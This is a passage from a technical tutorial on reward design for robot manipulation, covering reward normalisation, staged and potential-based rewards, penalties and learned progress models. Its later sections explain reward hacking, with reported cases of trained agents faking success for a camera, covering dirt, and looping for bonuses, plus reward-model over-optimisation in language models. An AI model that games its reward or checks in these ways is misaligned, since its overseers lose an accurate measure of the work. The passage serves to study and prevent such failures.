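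PopArt also limits the effect of a single faulty target. If its running estimates use a step size of 0.0001, no normalised target can be more than 100 from zero, whatever its original size. But a target of 10,000 would raise the estimated standard deviation to about 100, and the estimate would take tens of thousands of updates to return to its usual level. Until then, ordinary differences between actions would be very small in the critic's normalised targets.

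#### Keeping returns within a range

Dividing returns by their standard deviation can fail when training goes well. If the gripper succeeds every time by nearly the same route, its returns might average 0.794 with a standard deviation of only 0.01, and normalisation would scale that average to about 79. Lee and colleagues saw this on easy tasks, where the inflated values exceeded the range their critic could represent. They also track the largest return so far and make the divisor large enough to keep it within that range.

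*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) likewise divides each task's rewards by the largest return the agent has achieved on that task. It adds αH/(1 − γ) to the divisor, where H is the policy's entropy, to account for the entropy bonus.

A running maximum never falls, so one erroneous return can permanently shrink later rewards. If the critic's range ends at 10 and a simulator error produces a return of 10,000, the program divides every later reward by at least 1,000, which reduces a success bonus of 1 to 0.001 or less. Capping each raw reward before normalisation would prevent this.

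### Critics that predict over value bins

Many recent critics divide a range of possible values into bins and predict a probability for each bin, instead of outputting a single number. The value estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities. As in classification, training uses the cross-entropy loss, which compares the predicted probabilities with target probabilities.

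*XQC* (2025) shows why a cross-entropy loss makes training less sensitive to reward scale. Its gradient with respect to the prediction is bounded, whereas the gradient of a squared-error loss grows without limit as the error grows. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) found this kind of loss crucial in its ablations. In *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025) prove that the average absolute error of a value estimate is a better guide to the quality of the resulting policy than the average squared error, and that cross-entropy losses are better suited to reducing absolute error.

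The designer still has to choose the range. The baseline in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Osa and Harada, 2026) has 128 bins from −100 to 100, each about 1.56 wide. With these bins, the values from 0 to 1 in the worked example with a bonus of 1 would span less than one bin's width, and the difference between stepping forward and standing still would be about 0.5% of a bin. The method spreads each target over neighbouring bins, so the critic can still represent such differences, but the signal is weak. *FastDSAC* (2026) makes the same objection to fixed bins for fine control.

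A range that is too narrow acts like clipping. Suppose the critic's bins stop at 50 and the program counts any higher value as 50. With the closeness reward 1 − tanh(10d) and a bonus of 100, finishing from 0.04 m is worth 100 and hovering there forever is worth 62. The critic values both at 50, so the arm cannot learn that finishing is better, even though the bonus is large enough.

Chang and colleagues train the ends of the bin range along with the critic. Their loss penalises both a wide range and targets that fall outside it. On 11 simulated control tasks, the learned range matched a fixed one on most and was better on several, especially those with humanoid robots. On two tasks, however, neither the learned nor the fixed range clearly improved on a critic without bins. Without the penalty on width, the range expanded without limit, because a critic that puts every target in the same bin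 has almost no classification error.

Lee and colleagues measured the contribution of each part of their method on 57 simulated tasks, mostly involving movement and balance.

| Version | Average normalised score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.892 |
| Without keeping returns in range | 0.868 |
| Without reward scaling | 0.852 |
| Squared error instead of bins | 0.846 |

Each change lowered the average, but the reduced versions had only three runs each and their uncertainty ranges overlap the full method's. The benefit was clearest on five standard locomotion tasks, where replacing the bins with squared error lowered the score from 1.617 to 1.343.

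Nauman and colleagues' benchmarks include manipulation tasks, such as Meta-World and a simulated hand that handles 85 objects, but their detailed comparison used nine humanoid tasks. In that comparison, normalising returns only partly evened out update sizes across tasks, while adding bins and cross-entropy balanced them well and improved final scores. The larger critic network contributed more, about 62% of the total improvement.

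## Tasks with several stages and penalties

In a reaching task, the distance to the target is enough to measure progress. To stack one brick on another, an arm must reach the first brick, grasp it, carry it and let go, and no single distance measures progress through all four stages. Designers therefore often reward each stage separately. This gives the arm new ways to collect reward without finishing the task, such as stopping at a stage with a high reward or repeating one.

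### Stacking Lego bricks

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. An untrained arm almost never stacks a brick by chance, so they also rewarded the earlier stages.

| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
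|---|---|---|
| Reach | Fingertips close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | First brick on top of the second | 1 |

The arm received these amounts at every step while the condition held, and stacking did not end the episode. A policy that stacked the brick early could therefore earn more than 100. The fullest version added two rewards that varied smoothly with distance. One rose from 0 to 0.125 as the fingers approached the brick, and the other rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carried the brick towards its target position.

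Popov and colleagues trained ten arms with each version of the reward.

| Rewards | Result |
|---|---|
| Stack only | Learned nothing |
| Grasp and stack | Learned to grasp, very slowly |
| Reach, grasp and stack | Learned to grasp much sooner, but got no further |
| All three, plus the smooth rewards | Learned the full task |

In the third version, an arm holding the brick earned 0.25 per step wherever it moved, so the reward did not indicate which way to carry the brick. The smooth carrying reward added that information.

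Changing where episodes began also helped. When some episodes started with the brick already in the gripper, every version except the sparse one improved, and a few arms learned the full task with only the grasp and stack rewards. When episodes started at random points along a trained policy's route, all ten arms learned the task within a million steps with the stack reward alone. The best policies stacked the brick in 95.5% of 1,000 attempts from random starting positions.

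### Three failures

While designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues ran into three failures. In the first, the arm flipped the brick over instead of picking it up. The program measured the brick's height at the wrong point, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as its bottom face, so turning the brick upside down raised the measured height. In a later comment, Krakovna and colleagues clarified that the arm received a fixed reward once that face was above 3 cm, so lifting the brick higher did not increase the reward.

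Using the faulty measurement as a potential would have done less damage. The arm would have gained 0.25 for flipping the brick but lost it by the end of the episode, so stacking would still have been the best policy.

In the second failure, the arm learned a grasp that was useless for stacking. The grasp reward was the same for every way of holding the brick, and the arm settled on one grasp before it had any experience stacking. A more specific condition can help. For example, *Task-Oriented Grasping Using Reinforcement Learning with a Contextual Reward Machine* (2025) also scores the quality of a successful grasp, using the range of forces that each contact can resist without slipping.

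In the third failure, the arm kept hold of the brick because the grasp reward stopped before the stack reward began. Suppose 20 steps remain and stacking takes 10 steps, during which the arm earns nothing. Holding on earns the grasp reward of 0.25 on every step, for a total of 5. Stacking earns 1 on each of the last 10 steps if it succeeds, for a total of 10, and nothing if it fails. Letting go is better only if stacking succeeds more than half the time. Discounting at 0.99 raises this threshold to about 53%.

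The required chance of success depends on how much time is left.

| Steps left | Chance of success needed, without discounting |
|---|---|
| 140 | 27% |
| 40 | 33% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 14 | 88% |
| 13 or fewer | Letting go never pays |

A half-trained arm that often fumbles the release may therefore earn more reward by continuing to hold the brick, but then it gets no practice at letting go.

#### Making the release worthwhile

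The designer can shorten the gap without reward or increase the reward for the later stage. The smooth carrying reward shortens the gap, because the arm keeps receiving reward until it lets go. But it also raises the reward for holding the brick near its destination to almost 0.5 per step. If 20 steps remain and only two of them are unrewarded, letting go must succeed about 56% of the time to match the reward for holding on.

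ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube* gives a more recent design, in which every stage pays more than the one before.

| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Reaching for the cube | 0 to 2 |
| Holding the cube | 4 to 5 |
| Cube in place on the other cube | 6 to 7 |
| Cube in place, at rest and released | 8 |

Once the cube is in place, the reward also rises as the gripper opens. Holding the cube still in its final position earns between 6.5 and 7 per step, so a successful release always raises the reward. A failed release lowers it to 2 or less. If the arm could not pick the cube up again, it would need at least a 75% chance of success to justify letting go.

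This reward also depends on the episode continuing after success. If the training program ends the episode on success, the arm receives 8 once, but it would earn at least 13 by holding the cube for two more steps. The hovering condition then applies as it does for reaching.

*Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) trains mobile robots to carry an object together and rewards them directly for releasing it. A robot that has reached the fifth of six stages earns extra reward when its probability of gripping falls below one half. The reward for releasing the object at the goal has ten times the weight of the reward for grasping it.

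Staged rewards remain common. *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (2026) combines approach, grasp and transport rewards for picking and placing. It treats pushing and sliding as single-step tasks and uses no stages for them.

### Bonuses for events

Instead of paying for a grasp at every step, a designer can pay once when it happens. The arm then earns nothing by holding on, but it can earn the bonus again by dropping the brick and picking it up. If each new grasp earns 0.25 and the arm repeats it every 10 steps, the return from the first grasp onwards is

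0.25 + 0.25γ¹⁰ + 0.25γ²⁰ + … = 0.25/(1 − γ¹⁰) ≈ 2.6.

This is more than the success bonus of 1. Even if only 200 steps remain, the arm earns about 2.3. If stacking takes the same 10 steps as another drop and grasp, B must exceed 2.6 for stacking to be better. In general, a bonus of e that the arm can collect every k steps is worth e/(1 − γᵏ), so a faster cycle needs a larger success bonus.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a program trained to play the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The program earned a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and it learned to circle through the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

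The same question arises for any bonus on moving to the next stage, such as the one that *Task-Oriented Grasping Using Reinforcement Learning with a Contextual Reward Machine* gives for passing from approach to grasping. If the arm can fall back a stage and advance again, the designer must keep it from gaining extra reward that way. Paying each bonus only once per episode works, but the critic then needs an input recording which bonuses the arm has already received. The other solution is to subtract the bonus when the arm falls back, which leads to potential-based shaping.

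### A staged potential

Ng, Harada and Russell included a potential for subgoals in their 1999 paper. In their example, which Klassen presents, an agent on a grid must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. Each step costs 1 and there is no discounting. The potential is

Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5,

where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal. The 0.5 treats the agent as halfway to its next subgoal. If t is 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. The state must record which flags the agent has collected, because otherwise the same square could have several potentials.

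The Lego rewards can serve as a potential Φ in the same way. Φ rises from 0 at the start to 0.125 when the arm is beside the brick, jumps to 0.25 when the arm grasps it, and rises towards 0.5 as the arm carries it to the stack. Φ is zero whenever the episode ends. The base reward is a bonus of B for stacking.

Suppose the arm drops the brick, waits beside it for eight steps and picks it up again.

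| Move | Event bonus | Staged potential |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the brick | 0 | −0.126 |
| Wait for eight steps | 0 | −0.010 |
| Grasp it again | 0.25 | 0.123 |
| Discounted total | 0.228 | −0.024 |
| Hold the brick for ten steps instead | 0 | −0.024 |

With the event bonus, dropping the brick and picking it up again earns 0.228 more than holding it. The two earn the same with the potential, because both take ten steps and start and end with the brick in the gripper. Dropping the brick also delays stacking, so with the potential it can only reduce the return.

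#### Learned stages

Two methods from 2026 compute staged potentials from a robot's own observations. *AtomicRL* (2026) defines the potential as the number of the current subtask plus a fraction for progress within it. The fraction is always below 1, so advancing to the next subtask raises the potential more than any progress within the current one.

*AtomicRL* sets the shaping reward to zero on the last step of each episode, including time-outs. The arm therefore keeps the shaping reward it has already accumulated, whereas setting the potential to zero would cancel it. With the Lego potential, suppose dropping the brick ends the episode. An arm that drops it right beside the stack on step 34 keeps about 0.36, while one that succeeds on step 200 earns only about 0.20 in total. *AtomicRL* also changes the weight of the shaping reward gradually during training. If the weight reaches zero, this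 fault disappears, though the arm may already have learned from it.

Xu and colleagues' second potential, which depends on the best progress so far, is also staged. It divides the range of the first potential into equal levels and gives a bonus the first time the arm reaches each one, so regrasping a dropped object earns no second bonus.

A language model writes the program that computes the first potential, and the method scores each candidate on the demonstrations. Part of the score is the share of steps on which γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is not negative. This favours potentials that reward an arm for following the demonstration, so progress is less likely to earn a negative reward.

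### Effort, collision and time penalties

A penalty for effort should change the best policy, since the designer wants the arm to move differently. It therefore belongs in the base reward, along with penalties for collisions and time. The designer can then add potential-based shaping, which preserves the best policy for that base reward.

Turning a penalty into a potential would cancel its effect. If contact with an obstacle lowered the potential, the arm would lose reward on touching the obstacle and regain it on moving away.

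Since penalties can change the best policy, the designer must choose their size with care. Suppose every step in which the gripper moves costs c. The direct route in the worked example takes 24 moves, which cost 21.4c after discounting, and earns 0.794 for success. Reaching the target is worthwhile only if

c < 0.794/21.4 ≈ 0.037.

Above that limit, the best policy is to stay still. An algorithm that learns to do so has optimized its reward correctly, even though it looks like it failed to learn. With a success bonus of 10, the limit would be 0.37.

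Many designers penalise the square of the action instead, which favours slow movement. With a penalty of 0.04 for a full-speed step, the direct route has a return of −0.06. At half speed, the penalty is only 0.01 per step, so the return is 0.24 even though the gripper needs 48 steps. The arm therefore slows down, whereas a fixed penalty of 0.04 per step would have stopped it altogether.

A time penalty applies whether or not the arm moves, so the robot can no longer avoid it by standing still, but it can by ending the episode. If a collision ends the episode and the gripper can cause one on its first step, a time penalty above about 0.039 gives colliding a higher return than reaching the target.

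If a collision doesn't end the episode, its penalty must outweigh the benefit of the time it saves. Suppose scraping past an obstacle shortens the route from 34 steps to 24, which raises the discounted bonus from 0.718 to 0.794. A discounted penalty of more than 0.076 then makes the longer route better. A much larger penalty can make the arm avoid the target, as a large failure penalty can.

### A weight outside the difference

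The general reward formula that Narendra and colleagues use for several manipulation tasks combines all of these elements: a success reward, a shaping term, increments for events, and penalties for actions, joint movement, collisions and time. They label the shaping term potential-based and write it as

γ_Φ [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)].

γ_Φ is a weight that the designer tunes, separate from the discount factor of 0.99. The theorem requires the discount factor to multiply only Φ(s′). Setting γ_Φ to 0.99 would therefore still give the wrong form, because γ_Φ multiplies both potentials.

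The weight w itself is not a problem, because w[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] is potential-based, with wΦ as its potential. The published term omits γ, so it equals this expression plus a small reward for closeness, w(1 − γ)Φ(s′). If Φ lies between 0 and 1, this extra reward can add at most 0.21w over the 24 steps that most of the tasks allow, or 0.38w over the 48 steps of the longest one.

The formula also makes no exception for the final state, so an arm that runs out of time keeps the reward for its progress. In the earlier example of a risky last move from a potential of 0.9, with a success reward of α, attempting the move is better than waiting for the time limit only if its chance of success exceeds

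0.9w/(α + w).

If w equals α, this gives the same 45% as before. If the success reward is ten times the weight, the limit is about 8%. Narendra and colleagues describe their success reward as high, so the distortion may be small in practice. Their experiments do not test this, because they compare robots with different inputs, all trained with the same kind of reward.

The event increments need a separate check to see whether undoing an event subtracts what achieving it added. If it does, dropping and regrasping an object earns almost nothing. Otherwise, the arm can collect the same increment repeatedly. The remaining terms are penalties and belong in the base reward.

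### Five trajectories to check before training

A designer can find many of these faults without training anything, by calculating the return of a few fixed behaviours. Direct success, hovering, oscillating, early failure, and dropping and regrasping cover the main exploits. The calculation should use the same discount factor, clipping and time limit as the training program.

Suppose the worked example has a brick at the target. The gripper grasps it on step 24 and needs 10 more moves to stack it, so direct success comes on step 34 and ends the episode. Each move carries a penalty of 0.005. The 200-step limit is a real deadline, and the program clips every reward at 1.

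The good reward combines a success bonus of 1 with the staged potential, and Φ is set to zero whenever an episode ends. The bad reward combines a success bonus of 5, the one-sided progress reward max(0, progress), and 0.25 for each new grasp. The hovering arm stops 0.04 m from the brick, and the oscillating arm moves back and forth between 0.04 m and 0.06 m from it. The arm that drops the brick grasps it again every 10 steps, moves throughout, and earns no further progress reward.

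| Trajectory | Good reward | Bad reward before clipping | Bad reward after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct success | 0.573 | 4.500 | 1.632 |
| Hover until the deadline | −0.103 | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| Oscillate until the deadline | −0.433 | 1.702 | 1.702 |
| Collide on the first step | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Drop and regrasp until the deadline | −0.433 | 2.159 | 2.159 |

The bad reward passes before clipping because the bonus of 5 outweighs the repeated small rewards. Clipping reduces the bonus to 1 but leaves the small rewards unchanged, so oscillating and regrasping both earn more than success. Clipping at 1 does not affect the good reward because none of its values exceeds 1.

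Under the good reward, as under −d, an arm that has not yet discovered how to do the task loses less reward by colliding immediately than by hovering. Adding a collision penalty of 0.5 to the base reward would make an immediate collision the worst of the five.

An arm may earn the most by collecting the small rewards first and the bonus last, so designers can also calculate the total reward for a version of each exploit that finishes the task just before the deadline. Replaying the movements in the simulator with the actual reward code is safer than working from the formula, because it also catches programming errors. A replay of the Lego arm flipping its brick would have exposed the faulty height measurement, but only if the designer had thought to test that movement.

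## When the reward measures the wrong thing

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy of the base reward, even if that reward is faulty. In the earlier example of a success switch that misfires ten steps from the start, shaping with −d/0.50 adds 1 to the return at both the faulty spot and the real target, so the return at the faulty spot is still 0.12 higher. A designer still needs to check that the success signal is accurate, even after removing every incentive to hover, oscillate or crash.

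### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. It compares the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is the reward the arm actually receives. Let J_true(π) and J_proxy(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under the two rewards. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

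J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the measured return while lowering the real one. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Suppose every attempt ends in a real success, a fake success that the sensor records as real, or an obvious failure. The true reward is 1 for a real success, and the proxy reward is 1 for a real or fake one. Without discounting, two policies might compare as follows.

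| Policy | Real successes | Fake successes | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 50% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Moving from A to B raises the proxy and lowers the true return, so the proxy is hackable.

Whether a proxy reward can be hacked depends on which policies are compared. If the arm had only three policies, always succeeding, always faking success and always failing, switching between them would never raise the proxy return while lowering the true return, or the reverse. Skalse and colleagues show that every finite set of policies has some informative, unhackable proxy. But if policies can choose actions at random, two rewards that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return.

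This happens because a return is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy visits that state and takes that action. In the example, each policy is a point on a plane, with its rate of real successes on one axis and its rate of fake successes on the other. Policies with equal true returns lie along parallel lines, and policies with equal proxy returns lie along parallel lines that run in a different direction. A small change to the policy can therefore raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not prevent this, because the change can be arbitrarily small.

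Potential-based shaping passes this test relative to the base reward because it preserves the whole ranking of policies. A success signal that differs at all from what the designer intended almost never passes. Nearly every practical reward therefore counts as hackable under this definition, which doesn't measure how much harm training is likely to do.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to that practical question. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and it is hackable if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the base policy does. In the paper's traffic example, average speed correlates with short commutes under typical human driving, but the policy that maximises average speed earns less true reward than human drivers do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less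 strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

In the three-outcome example with discounting, an arm that can fake success sooner than it can achieve it eventually learns to fake it every time, so its true return falls to zero. If real success is quicker, the policy that maximizes the proxy reward is also the one the designer wants.

### A hand in front of the camera

Faking success is often quicker for a robot than completing the task. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which a person repeatedly watches two short video clips and chooses the one closer to the goal. The program fits a reward function to these choices, then trains on it. In one simulated task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

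Dharna and colleagues note that the evaluators saw the scene from only one viewpoint. A single image gives little information about depth, so a hand anywhere on the line between the camera and the object can appear to touch it. The hand never has to travel farther to reach that line than to reach the object. Suppose the gripper in the worked example starts 0.50 m from the target, on the camera's side, at 45 degrees to the line of sight. It needs 17 steps to come within 0.02 m of the line and 24 to reach the target. If the judge accepts both, the fake success returns 0.851 and the real one 0.794.

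The fake is also easier to learn, because the robot doesn't have to control its contact with the object. Adding thick white lines to the scene fixed the problem by helping the evaluators judge depth.

### Sound shaping beside a faulty sensor

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small test that combines potential-based shaping with a faulty objective. A simulated robot has 40 steps to deal with four pieces of dirt on a 5×5 grid. It can vacuum up a piece and carry it to a bin, or cover the piece with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, so covering a piece raises the count as much as removing it, and so does picking up a piece and never delivering it. The true objective counts only deliveries to the bin.

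The robot's reward was the change in the sensor count plus a shaping term based on its distance from the nearest dirt or, when it was carrying a piece, from the bin. The shaping helped the robot find the dirt. But covering a piece takes one action, while delivering it takes a trip across the grid, and the sensor reward was no higher for delivery. After 500 episodes, the robot reached a sensor count of 23 out of a possible 24 but had delivered no dirt to the bin.

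Osei then subtracted 2 for every piece the robot covered and for any piece it still carried at the end. The retrained robot stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four pieces. Its final sensor count was again 23, so the sensor could not distinguish the two robots.

The penalty works because of an exact identity. Every piece that raises the sensor count ends up delivered, covered or still in the robot's hands, so

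sensor gain = deliveries + pieces covered or still carried.

Before discounting and shaping, subtracting 2 for each piece in the last group makes the total reward equal to the number of deliveries minus the number of pieces covered or still carried. Subtracting 1 instead would make it equal to the true objective. The penalty therefore corrects the base reward, and the designer could write it only because they already knew every way to fool the sensor.

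The experiment does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the retrained robot also drew half of each training batch from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the robot slipped back towards its old behaviour. Both robots trained on a single layout. The first robot's count of 23 also implies a gain of three from a clean start of 20, but the reported check of the identity lists a gain of two.

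### How a rising score can lower success

The cleaning robot never learned the real task. Over-optimisation can be harder to notice, because the real success rate improves at first.

Suppose a training program tests n candidate behaviours and keeps the one with the highest score. The candidates' real success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score normally equals the success rate. But one candidate in 1,000 triggers a measurement error that gives it a score of 10, although it never succeeds. The table shows the average result for the behaviour the program keeps.

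| Candidates tried | Average score | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 50% |
| 30 | 1.23 | 94% |
| 100 | 1.85 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 6.69 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 0% |

A search over a few candidates rarely includes one that the reward wrongly scores highly, so the highest-scoring candidate is usually a better behaviour. A longer search is more likely to include an overrated candidate, which is then always chosen because it scores highest. As the number of candidates grows, the score keeps rising, but success peaks at around 30 candidates and then collapses. Reinforcement learning adjusts one policy gradually instead of choosing from a list, but it also moves towards whatever scores highest, including the largest reward errors it can find.

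#### Heavy-tailed errors

The size of the rare errors matters as well as their frequency. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied this for language models trained with a reward model learned from human feedback. Designers often add a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The penalty is meant to keep the policy out of regions where the learned reward is unreliable.

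Whether this works depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how quickly errors become rarer as they grow. Suppose the new policy behaves like the original model 99.9% of the time and otherwise produces the outputs with the largest errors, which the original model would produce once in a trillion attempts. The KL divergence between the two is only about 0.02.

With a light tail, where the chance of an error above x falls as e⁻ˣ, those outputs have errors of about 28 or more, and the change adds about 0.03 to the average reward. With a heavy tail, where the chance falls as 1/x², the errors exceed one million, and the same change adds at least 1,000. In both cases, the policy's real usefulness hardly changes, because 99.9% of its outputs stay the same.

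Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. When the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy become arbitrarily useful. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, but they warn that future reward functions may not, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in practice.

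#### What a bound can and cannot do

Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail. If no output can score above 1, errors in 0.1% of attempts add at most 0.001 to the average reward, so rare errors are no longer worth pursuing.

A bound does not help against an error that the policy can trigger every time. If the program in the table capped all scores at 1, the faulty candidates would still score 1, slightly more than any other candidate, and a long search would still choose them.

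#### From language models to arms

The tail argument is about the distribution of errors, so it also applies to an arm that starts from a capable pre-trained policy and is trained with a KL penalty for departing from it. The penalty would do little to protect an arm that learns from scratch, because that arm has no capable policy to stay near.

Robot rewards can also have heavy tails. One example is the closeness reward 1/d, where d is the measured distance to the target. If errors in the measured position are spread smoothly in three dimensions around the target, the chance of a reward above x is the chance that a reading falls within 1/x metres of the target, which is proportional to 1/x³. This tail is heavy up to the limit set by the sensor's resolution.

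A language model in this setting usually receives one score for a finished answer. A robot arm may instead receive a reward at every step, so even a bounded error in that reward can add up over many steps, as it did at the shiny bracket.

### Progress models learned from robot data

Many researchers now train a network to estimate a robot's progress from camera images. The network can be wrong in states its training data did not cover, and a policy that is still learning visits many such states. Two methods from 2026 try to make the estimates more reliable when the robot makes mistakes, but they use the estimates in very different ways.

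#### Dream2Reward

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Dream2Reward* that a failed attempt can look like an advanced stage of the task. For example, a robot that has just dropped an object beside its goal may get a high progress score. Their model therefore scores movements instead of positions. It uses recent images and a written instruction to predict how the scene would change over the next half second if the task were going well, then compares this prediction with what happened. They train it only on successful demonstrations by robots and people.

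The comparison uses a compressed representation of each image. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the predicted and actual changes, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one. Let m be the size of the smaller change divided by the size of the larger. The score is

c × m − 0.3(1 − m),

clipped to between −1 and 1.

| Change in the scene | Score |
|---|---|
| Expected direction and size | 1.00 |
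| Expected direction, half the expected size | 0.35 |
| No change | −0.30 |
| Opposite direction, expected size | −1.00 |

In 400 recordings of a real robot, a randomly chosen success had a higher average score than a randomly chosen failure 95% of the time. The figure was 93% for Robometer, another learned reward model, and 41% for the progress model from *Robo-Dopamine*, which is worse than chance.

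This test may be easier than it looks. Of the 234 successes, 200 were human demonstrations, while all the failures came from a trained policy. A model that could only tell human demonstrations from policy rollouts would also score about 93%.

Zhang and colleagues then trained simulated arms from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave door, using only the learned rewards. With Dream2Reward, the arms succeeded almost every time by the end of training. With the *Robo-Dopamine* model, they learned neither task, although their measured reward often rose. Among the 20% of checkpoints with the highest measured reward on the microwave task, the real success rate was 100% with Dream2Reward and 0.5% with the *Robo-Dopamine* model. Since success hardly rose with the *Robo-Dopamine* model, those arms optimised the wrong thing from the start rather than improving first and then getting worse.

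The comparison does not test *Robo-Dopamine*'s full method. The arms received the rescaled progress estimate itself as the reward at every step, with no separate reward for success. This is a closeness reward, which can favour waiting in a state that looks nearly finished.

Dream2Reward is not potential-based either, so it has no guarantee against loops. Suppose the image representation changes in proportion to the gripper's movement. A gripper that jerks backwards by four times the expected distance scores −0.475 because the movement has the wrong direction and size. It can then return in four movements of the expected size, scoring 1 for each, for a net gain of about 3.5. The trained arms evidently did not settle into such a loop.

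The researchers also used the rewards to train critics on fixed sets of real-robot recordings, then used the critics to guide an existing policy. Across four tasks, the success rate was 34.5% with Dream2Reward, 28% with Robometer, 22.5% with the *Robo-Dopamine* model and 17% without guidance. Each figure comes from 200 attempts, so Dream2Reward's improvement over no guidance is clear, but its lead over Robometer could be due to chance.

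#### Event2Reward

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the progress score but changes how the model learns it. The usual method labels each image in a successful demonstration with the fraction of time elapsed. This works while everything goes well, but elapsed time keeps rising even when the robot drops a cup. It is hard to say whether the robot is then 20% or 30% finished, but it has clearly made less progress than it had just before the drop.

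The researchers therefore annotated stalls, setbacks and recoveries in a large collection of real-robot recordings. Training combines elapsed-time labels from clean successes with comparisons from these events. The training loss penalises the model if it scores a dropped cup too high relative to the moment before the drop.

The resulting score, between 0 and 1, serves as a potential that is zero whenever an episode ends. A separate success reward comes from the simulator's own test or, on real robots, from a person. At the time limit, the simulation experiments set both the potential and the critic's estimate of later reward to zero. Setting both to zero introduces no error from the cut-off.

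Across 40 tasks in LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, the average success rate was 62.5% with this shaping and 44.4% with the sparse reward alone. On real robots, after 30 minutes of training, the average was 60.0% with shaping and about 23% with the sparse reward on three insertion tasks, and 90.0% and about 67% on three other manipulation tasks.

An ablation on four longer tasks shows why the model needs both kinds of label. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training, and how often the model correctly scored the state after a setback lower than the state before the setback.

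| Training labels | Average success rate | Setbacks scored correctly | Typical range of scores in a recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 19.6% | 42% | 0.59 |
| Comparisons only | 8.3% | 59% | 0.002 |
| Both | 36.7% | 54% | 0.51 |

A model trained only on comparisons ranked states most accurately, but it gave them almost identical scores, so the shaping reward was close to zero. Even the best version misjudged nearly half of the setbacks, but it still helped.

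A model can judge whole attempts well without being useful for shaping. Another version also learned to tell which of two recordings was better. It chose the success over the failure about 95% of the time, but shaping based on its output worked no better than shaping based on elapsed time alone.

Nie and colleagues also tested the *Robo-Dopamine* progress model as a potential alongside the simulator's success reward. The arms averaged 47.5%, slightly better than with the sparse reward. Zhang and colleagues used the same family of estimates as the whole objective, and the arms learned nothing. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed, and because Nie and colleagues started from a pre-trained policy and adapted the progress model to each task. Still, it fits the theorem that errors in a potential, unlike errors in the objective, leave the best policy unchanged.

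#### When the progress score also decides success

*Robo-Dopamine* uses its model's estimate as the potential and also counts the task as a success once that estimate reaches 0.95. This lets a robot train without a person watching, but it puts the model's errors back into the base reward.

Suppose the robot has finished 60% of the task, but an unusual camera view makes the model estimate 96%. If the estimate serves only as a shaping potential, the robot gains about 0.36 in reward when it reaches that view and loses it when it leaves. If the estimate also decides success, the robot receives the full success reward for reaching that view, and no later step takes it back. When the false success is quicker to reach than the real one, the best policy is to seek out the false success.

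In a test on 180 recordings, the model was right 92.8% of the time about whether the robot had completed the task. It was more accurate than the general-purpose models in the same test, but accuracy on a fixed set of recordings is weak evidence of what happens when a policy trains against the model.

A small error rate can also matter early in training. Suppose the policy succeeds in 10% of attempts and the model wrongly accepts 5% of the failures. These false successes make up 4.5% of all attempts, so almost a third of the rewarded attempts are failures. Training makes both real and false successes more frequent.

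### Rewards written by language models

A designer can also end up with the wrong objective by asking a language model to write the reward. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 written descriptions of 13 simulated tasks and asked it for reward functions in Python. The two common faults were "reward flooding", in which small rewards at every step together outweigh the reward for success, and misunderstanding the simulator, for example by using the wrong number for an action. Shaping too weak to guide the agent was rarer.

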